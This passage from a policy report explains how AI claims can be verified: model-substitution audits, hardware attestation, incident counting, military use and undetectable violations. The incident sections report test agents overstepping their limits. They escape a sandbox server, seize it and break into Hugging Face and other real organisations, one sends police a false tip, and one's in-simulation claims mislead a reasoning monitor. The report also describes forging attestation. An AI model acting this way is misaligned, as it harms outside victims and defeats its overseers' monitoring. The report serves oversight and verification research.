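| A model caused only the incidents the developer reported | The developer and some victims | The developer's logs and victims' records |
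| Staff use models safely inside the company | Employees | Internal logs and insiders |
| A human takes each military decision | The armed forces | Military logs and insiders |

### Is the service running the declared model?

A company that sells access to a model can secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. A developer could also give regulators a version with strong safeguards and give customers a different version. The simplest check is to send the service the same prompts many times and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

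Suppose the declared model answers "heads" 70% of the time when asked to toss a coin, and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. If the service always uses the cheaper model, about 60 requests give an auditor a 90% chance of detecting the substitution, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest service. If it uses the cheaper model for only 10% of requests, the share of "heads" drops to 68%, and the auditor needs about 5,600 requests. In general, cutting the share of substituted answers by a factor of ten raises the number of requests needed about a hundredfold.

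Real tests compare longer answers to many prompts. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models, counting each company's version of each model separately. Eleven gave measurably different answers from those produced by the weights Meta had released. This doesn't prove cheating, because some companies may have compressed the model to save money, which customers might still want to know, and others may have set it up badly.

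The main difficulty is that services can honestly use different settings. They choose their own *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and may add hidden instructions. If either one moves the share of "heads" from 70% to 67%, that shift hides the two-point effect of a 10% substitution, and sending more requests won't help.

*API-TAIL* (2026) checks for a substituted model by looking for individual answers that the declared model would be very unlikely to write. Changing the temperature makes a whole batch of answers more or less likely together, while a substitute model produces some answers that remain unlikely at any temperature. The trial used 143,955 answers, including some from 26 honest services running two openly available models. Rival tests that also allowed for honest differences in settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests,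 even though about 20 of the answers would have come from the wrong model.

The auditor also needs a copy of the declared model for comparison. The auditor can download one if the developer has published the weights, but outsiders have no copy of OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models. A government institute could save answers from the version it evaluated and later compare them with answers from the public service. If they differed, the developer would have to explain what had changed.

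*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists three requirements for a good audit: few false accusations, few missed substitutions, and reliable results even when the provider tries to evade the audit. The last is the hardest to meet, because a provider that recognises the auditor's account or prompts can send those requests to the model it claims to offer. Auditors can use ordinary accounts and questions to avoid being recognised, but they will still miss a special version that the developer gives to a single customer.

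### Signed statements from the hardware

The kind of chip that could sign records of a training run can also sign a statement of what a public service is running. This is called *attestation*, and it works roughly like this:

1. The chip's maker builds in a secret key and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and, if the system's designers include them, of the model's weights.
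3. A customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The number prevents the server from replaying an old statement.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those that the developer declared.

If an evaluator recorded the fingerprint of the version it tested, customers could confirm, without seeing the weights, that they were getting the same version. The signed software could also include the safeguards, so the developer couldn't remove a filter without changing the fingerprint.

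Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones. A phone sends data only to a server whose software fingerprint appears in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. But Apple designs the phones, the chips and the servers, so customers still have to trust Apple's keys.

Whoever operates the server can also forge a statement cheaply. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted the keys that recent Intel processors use for attestation. They could then make an Nvidia AI chip appear to be running with its protections on when it wasn't. Attestation should still deter a company from misreporting if it fears that a customer or employee would notice the equipment,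 but it probably won't deter a state that controls the building.

Even a genuine statement covers only the machine that signed it. A developer could attest every server in its public service and run a different model on machines it did not attest. To rule that out, inspectors would need a list of all the developer's chips. They face the same problem with training runs.

### What customers can learn about safeguards

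Customers can test safeguards by asking for things that the developer says it blocks. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with hacking. Of 300 such requests, about three should get through. If 10 do, the claim is probably false, because a filter that stops 99% would let that many through in only about one in 1,000 tests. The developer could reply that some of the requests were harmless, so both sides should agree on examples beforehand.

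These tests cover only the product that customers use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards on, was one of the models that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the attack that, to measure what the models could do, it had turned off the filters that block risky hacking work. A customer who tested the product that month could have confirmed that its safeguards worked without learning about the experiment.

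### How OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came to light

OpenAI's staff saw warnings for weeks before the attack, which began after agents broke out through a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI's account gives this sequence, which shows how little of it outsiders could see:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of the activity |
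| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the network, and they let the test continue | OpenAI's security staff |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and shut it down | OpenAI's security staff |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face saw an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public |
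| 19 July | A separate alert made OpenAI investigate its own agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' role | The public |

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the platform as a worried customer and asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

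In its complaint over the attack, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead attributes the discovery to the company's own alert on 19 July, although that alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned different activity. On either account, OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was happening.

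Hugging Face's records mattered because OpenAI could not edit them. If OpenAI had denied involvement, the server name might have been evidence against the denial. But the events of May and June had no outside victim with a reason to investigate, so a regulator could have learned of them only from OpenAI's logs or staff.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and within a day found three cases of models breaking into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

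In August, while gathering records for the non-profit evaluator METR, Anthropic's staff found test runs that the search had overlooked, including a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

If a regulator had asked Anthropic on 20 July how many organisations its models had broken into during its tests, an honest answer would have been none. At the end of July it would have been three, and in September four. Nothing new the models did between those dates would explain the increase. A low count from a developer that has barely searched is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a rising count may mean only that the developer has started looking.

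Automated searches can also make systematic mistakes. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the most worrying of the break-ins. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic had made a similar error in its first report, relying too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and corrected it in September.

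Victims can hold evidence of an incident without knowing that an AI model was responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but found it only after Anthropic told them where to look.

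Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases but does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names the public cannot ask the victims what happened. A regulator that received the names in confidence could ask them.

### What counts as an incident?

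Developers can search equally well and still report different numbers. In May 2026 Google's Gemini guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies during a hacking test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company in September, because it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment. Google said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the exercise and had stopped each time.

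That may well be true, but a company whose site Gemini had entered would probably call the entry an incident. If a law required developers to report every "misaligned" action, Google could have left out all three cases in good faith. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into someone else's system would cover them, whether or not they counted as misaligned.

Near misses need a definition as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that models exploited several mistakes in how its test environments were set up, without compromising any outside system. Another developer might not record such events. The clearest rule would count events that appear in logs, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been offline.

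With the same definition and access to the logs, an auditor could estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If a developer's search finds *a* incidents, an auditor's separate search finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly:

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the developer finds 40 incidents, the auditor finds 30, and 20 are the same. The estimated total is 60, but the two searches together found 50, so about 10 remain undiscovered. This assumes the searches are independent. If both use the same AI model to read the logs, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

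METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins may come closest to such an audit. Anthropic agreed to give METR records from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. This is better than relying on written answers, as METR partly did when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025. For that review, METR saw unredacted internal material, but it also asked the company to confirm assumptions that its assessment depended on, and could not publish the replies.

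An auditor with logs still has to know that they are complete. The auditor could compare the amount of text in the logs with the amount that the developer's chips produced, using separate records from the data centre. A large gap would show that the developer had left something out, but not what it was. Anthropic's and Google's break-ins both happened in tests involving an outside firm, Irregular, whose records could provide another comparison, although Irregular depends on developers for business.

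### Claims about military use

Governments sometimes say that a system is not in military use, or that a human makes each decision. Public documents can disprove the first claim. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military work, which Meta's licence banned. The evidence came from academic papers the researchers had published. A more secretive army would not have published them, and because anyone can download Llama, Meta had no logs that could have revealed the work.

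A weapon's use is harder to hide when it leaves wreckage. Iran denied in 2022 that it had supplied Russia with drones for the war in Ukraine. After Ukrainian forces recovered drones that matched Iranian designs, Iran admitted to sending a small number. An AI-guided weapon might similarly contain a chip or software that identifies its origin. An AI system that plans operations inside a headquarters leaves no wreckage, so contradicting a denial would probably require intercepted messages, contracts or testimony from someone who had used it.

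Evidence that a weapon exists also does little to show whether a person or the weapon chose its targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which the panel described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's report did not establish whether any drone had chosen its own target.

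Jamming could sometimes reveal whether a human chose a drone's target. If a drone loses its radio link and then attacks a vehicle that arrived afterwards, no human can have picked that vehicle. But a government could say that a human had approved the mission before launch, and whether that approval is enough depends on what the government promised.

AsiaOne reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of what Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, which is narrower, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and let AI choose every target for the rest of the day. The jammed drone would contradict only the first version.

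A human can also be involved without deciding much. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, an AI system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders could count the strikes, but they heard how long the officer spent on each target only because officers spoke to the magazine.

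Armies could keep a signed record of each approval and give its digital fingerprint to a neutral body, then reveal only the records of disputed strikes. Each record could show who approved the strike and how long the target had been on the screen. Most governments would hesitate to reveal even this to a rival, because it would expose how quickly their forces can act. The record could not show whether the officer had judged the evidence or simply accepted the machine's suggestion. Investigators would have to ask the officer, who would need a safe way to answer.

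## Where is detection hopeless, and what can be done there?

If an army keeps no signed record of its approvals and its officers stay silent, it can describe those approvals however it likes. Some other reports about AI are just as safe to falsify. Four questions help to identify them:

- Does the activity leave a physical trace?
- Do many people have to know about it?
- Is there a complete list to compare the report with?
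- Can someone discover the lie before it does its harm?

For a huge undeclared data centre, the answers are mostly yes. It gives off heat, it needs builders and suppliers, and chip makers' sales records may show that chips are missing. The largest sites also take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a rival has time to notice one before it trains anything. If all four answers are no, the lie is beyond detection by present means. These cases come close to that or reach it:

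| What the report hides or invents | Physical trace | People who must know | Complete list | Discovery before harm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research idea that makes training cheaper | Almost none | A few | None | Only if a monitored training run uses it | Tools |
| Small additional training | Very little | A few | None | Only if outsiders can test the model | Access |
| A copy of a model's weights | Almost none | One or two | None | Unlikely | Principle |
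| A capability nobody looked for | None | Nobody knows | None | Only if someone else finds it | Principle |
| A small secret state programme | Its chips | Perhaps dozens | Incomplete | Unlikely | Tools and access |
| A boast about a hidden system | None | A few | None | Possible, if the state has to prove it | Access |

Better tools or wider access might one day expose some of these lies, but others are impossible in principle for any inspector to rule out.

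### Research on eight chips

A developer can declare a training run's FLOP honestly and still hide the idea that made each FLOP achieve more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is sixfold. If a developer kept a tenfold improvement to itself, it could truthfully report staying just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a model that a rival would need almost 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

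The research behind these ideas often needs very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their models. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, while the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, used one machine with eight older chips.

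These figures probably make secret research look easier than it is. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, leaving out unpublished failures and most later tests at larger scale. Researchers are also using more hardware, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

Some ideas also show their full value only in large training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found. In one comparison, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design in a very small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A secret team with eight chips might therefore not recognise its best idea.

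In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world. The other evidence comes from people, since perhaps thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable models. But AI systems may come to do most of this research. A secret project would then need only computing power, because a government can copy an AI system without recruiting anyone.

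One of his most useful suggestions is to look for the idea when someone uses it, by having inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undisclosed methods. A secret team would want to use those clusters because they are much larger than anything it could hide. The review would not catch a team that had a large enough cluster of its own.

### Altered models and copied weights

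Small amounts of additional training can change a model substantially. DeepSeek turned V3, a general language model, into R1, which specialises in mathematics, coding and similar reasoning tasks. That step cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $294,000 covers about 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on the cluster that trained V3.

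The law often doesn't require companies to report such changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company modifying someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. R1's additional training cost about 5% as much as the original model. The Commission set the limit high to spare the many businesses that adapt models harmlessly, but a company below it can add a dangerous skill without having to declare the training.

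Outsiders can test the altered model if the company sells it. If the company uses it only internally, the evidence is in its logs and its employees' memories. A regulator with the right to inspect the logs and interview employees could probably discover the training, so this lie is hard to catch mainly because outsiders lack access.

Stolen model weights are harder to detect because copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state. The owner might catch the theft while data is leaving its network, but a government that succeeded could keep the model on a few drives and deny having it. Running the model would take far fewer chips than training it did.

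Inspectors also cannot confirm that a developer has kept a promise to delete a dangerous model, because a search that finds no copies doesn't prove that none exist. The developer could wipe 1,000 drives in front of them and keep another in a safe.

### Capabilities nobody looked for

A developer that never tested for a skill can truthfully say that it knows of no such skill, and no employee can contradict it. Testing cannot fully remove this limit, even in principle, because no test can rule out further ability, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally.

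*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each result as a minimum estimate of capability and describe the elicitation behind it. Independent testers would need funding to try what the developer could not. A regulator could then check whether the developer had looked for dangerous capabilities, though it could not confirm that none existed. This would also help settle what a developer "should know", especially if the law listed the dangers to test for.

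### Small state programmes and empty boasts

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about 15 years, and a secret AI programme could be far smaller. At the lowest leak rate Grimes estimated, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. His highest estimate, from the FBI case, is 60 times greater, and at that rate only about 40 people could keep a secret for that long with the same chance of exposure.

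Whether a secret gets out depends largely on what happens to those who reveal it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who argues that we should expect a secret to come out if people risk little and gain a lot by revealing it. Exposing a state is usually far more dangerous than exposing a company, so a state can probably keep a secret among many more people.

Scher and Thiergart note that spies, accidental leaks and interviews can add confidence that no secret programme exists. Such evidence falls well short of proof, and so do physical searches. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need fewer chips, the search for hidden computing will fail before other parts of verification do. Public researchers have located the buildings that house just 15% of the leading AI chips, although they looked only for large sites.

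The number of places to search also rises steeply when inspectors look for smaller sites. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. That is enough power for about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use a similar amount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a data centre could contain hidden rooms, so inspectors would have to search declared sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether better methods could find small sites or some will always be too small to find.

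Boasts are different because a state could easily prove a true one. Satellite searches for launch sites exposed Khrushchev's missile bluff, but rivals have no comparable site to look for when a state invents an AI system. If a government says its system can solve problems that no other can, a rival could give it a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. The government might refuse because it is bluffing, or because a demonstration would reveal too much. For example, it could not prove that it can break into a rival's networks without showing the rival which flaws to repair.

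Other governments could agree to ignore any AI capability that a state or developer boasts of but won't demonstrate. This would make bluffing less rewarding, but a government with a real system might then prove its claim by using the system in an attack.

### Training spread over many small sites

A determined developer could train a model above every existing or proposed compute threshold on many small sites that no registration rule covers, concludes Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. He recommends four countermeasures and rates how well each would work:

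| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| A chip registry that also verifies locations | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

Spreading out the work creates new risks for the cheat. The work then takes more chips in total, and more people to buy, install and repair them, any of whom could report the cheating. Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence of the others. Rahman thinks these measures and ordinary intelligence work could together make such training detectable again.

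His ratings are judgments, though, and nobody has tested the measures against a real evader. His conclusion also relies on estimates extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The low rating for whistleblowers against states matters most, because a state can also keep foreign inspectors out and remove its own chips from a registry.

### Rules about what outsiders can see

Where nobody can check a declaration, governments can instead regulate something they can observe. They could limit how many AI chips anyone may hold outside registered sites, or allow large clusters to run only code that inspectors have reviewed. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory's gate served a similar purpose.

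The weakness of such rules is that what can be observed is only a rough guide to the danger. A limit on chips also burdens hospitals and climate scientists, and it does little to restrict research. Barnett estimates that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed half of the innovations he studied.

Such rules also become outdated. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10,000 H100s today, about the number in the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, 100 chips will be enough in two years, and those fit in a shipping container. The same hundredfold drop would take six to seven years at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and about 14 months at the fast end. An agreement that restricted computing would probably slow this decline, since some research needs large experiments, but governments would still have to keep tightening the rules.

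### Watching the researchers

Governments could try to control the research directly. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where personal phones are banned, interviews, lie detectors, and official review of papers before publication. He guesses that banning the research would by itself cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. If he is right, most of the benefit would come from companies and investors obeying the law, and the researchers who carried on would be the hardest to catch.

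Surveillance would mostly affect innocent people. Suppose governments screen 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 are secretly doing banned work, with a method that catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 offenders and 999 innocent people. Lie detectors could easily do worse. Researchers who feared a false accusation might leave the field or avoid permitted work, including safety research, that resembled the banned kind.

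Scher warns that governments could also use these powers for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated reviews that examine code and report only possible violations to inspectors, and he notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. Whistleblower channels are even less intrusive because they don't require monitoring anyone. A government that wanted to restrict research could start with automated reviews and whistleblower channels, without monitoring researchers' private lives.

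### When refusing access counts as a breach

An agreement could make refusing inspectors a violation, whatever the state is hiding, much as EU law punishes developers for refusing to answer the Commission. The accuser would then have to prove only the refusal, which everyone can see.

Punishing states for refusing inspections would also punish honest ones. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 requests, and the state is cheating in 50 of these cases. If cheats refuse 80% of the time and honest states refuse 10% of the time to protect military secrets, inspectors will get 40 refusals from cheats and 95 from honest states. If every refusal were punished, only about 30% of the punishments would fall on states hiding a violation. Other states badly misread Iraq's refusals in the 1990s.

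If honest states refused only 1% of requests, the share of refusals that come from guilty states would rise to 81%. Treating refusal as a breach is therefore fair only if honest states can accept the inspections. Managed access would help, as would letting the host check what inspectors take away. Accusers should also face a limit on requests. Otherwise a government could keep asking to enter its rival's most sensitive bases until the rival refused, and then declare a breach.

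Even a fair rule works only when someone can ask to see a particular place or record. It could help with a suspicious warehouse or a developer's training logs, but not with a stolen model that might be on any drive in the country.

### Planning as if the report were false

Some precautions are worth taking without knowing whether a report is true. A developer can assume that a rival government has copied its weights, and a health ministry can prepare for a model that knows more biology than its developer reported. If $1 billion of precautions would prevent $50 billion of harm from a false report, they are worth buying when the chance that the report is false exceeds 2%.

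If a government treats every report as a lie, other countries have less reason to be honest. Suppose one country truthfully declares that it has stopped training larger models, and its rival carries on anyway in case the declaration is false. The first country has given up its programme and gained no restraint in return, so it would have done better to lie. The rival's reaction may also start a race, as the supposed missile gap helped to do.

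Repairing software, improving hospitals and guarding laboratories threaten nobody, so a government can do all of these and still reward honest declarations with restraint. If it instead built a secret AI programme in response to a suspected one, the other side would have reason to suspect it too. But defensive measures can't cover every danger, and a government that feared losing a war might not settle for them.

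### Agreements that cover less

Governments can also leave out of a treaty what they cannot check. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did this in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of underground tests and kept improving their weapons for more than 25 years.

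An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs and registered data centres but exclude research, small modifications and copied weights. Governments could then punish violations with more confidence and would have no reason to surveil researchers. But developers would move their effort into the excluded activities. Scher argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to restrict research as well as chips, because better methods would otherwise keep making the chip limits less effective.

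A narrow agreement is therefore better suited to slowing a race than to stopping one. It could also mislead the public if politicians presented a limit on large training runs as a limit on dangerous AI. Negotiators could reduce both problems by stating in the agreement what it does not cover, and by making its limits expire after perhaps two years unless governments renew them using new estimates of how much computing power a dangerous model needs.
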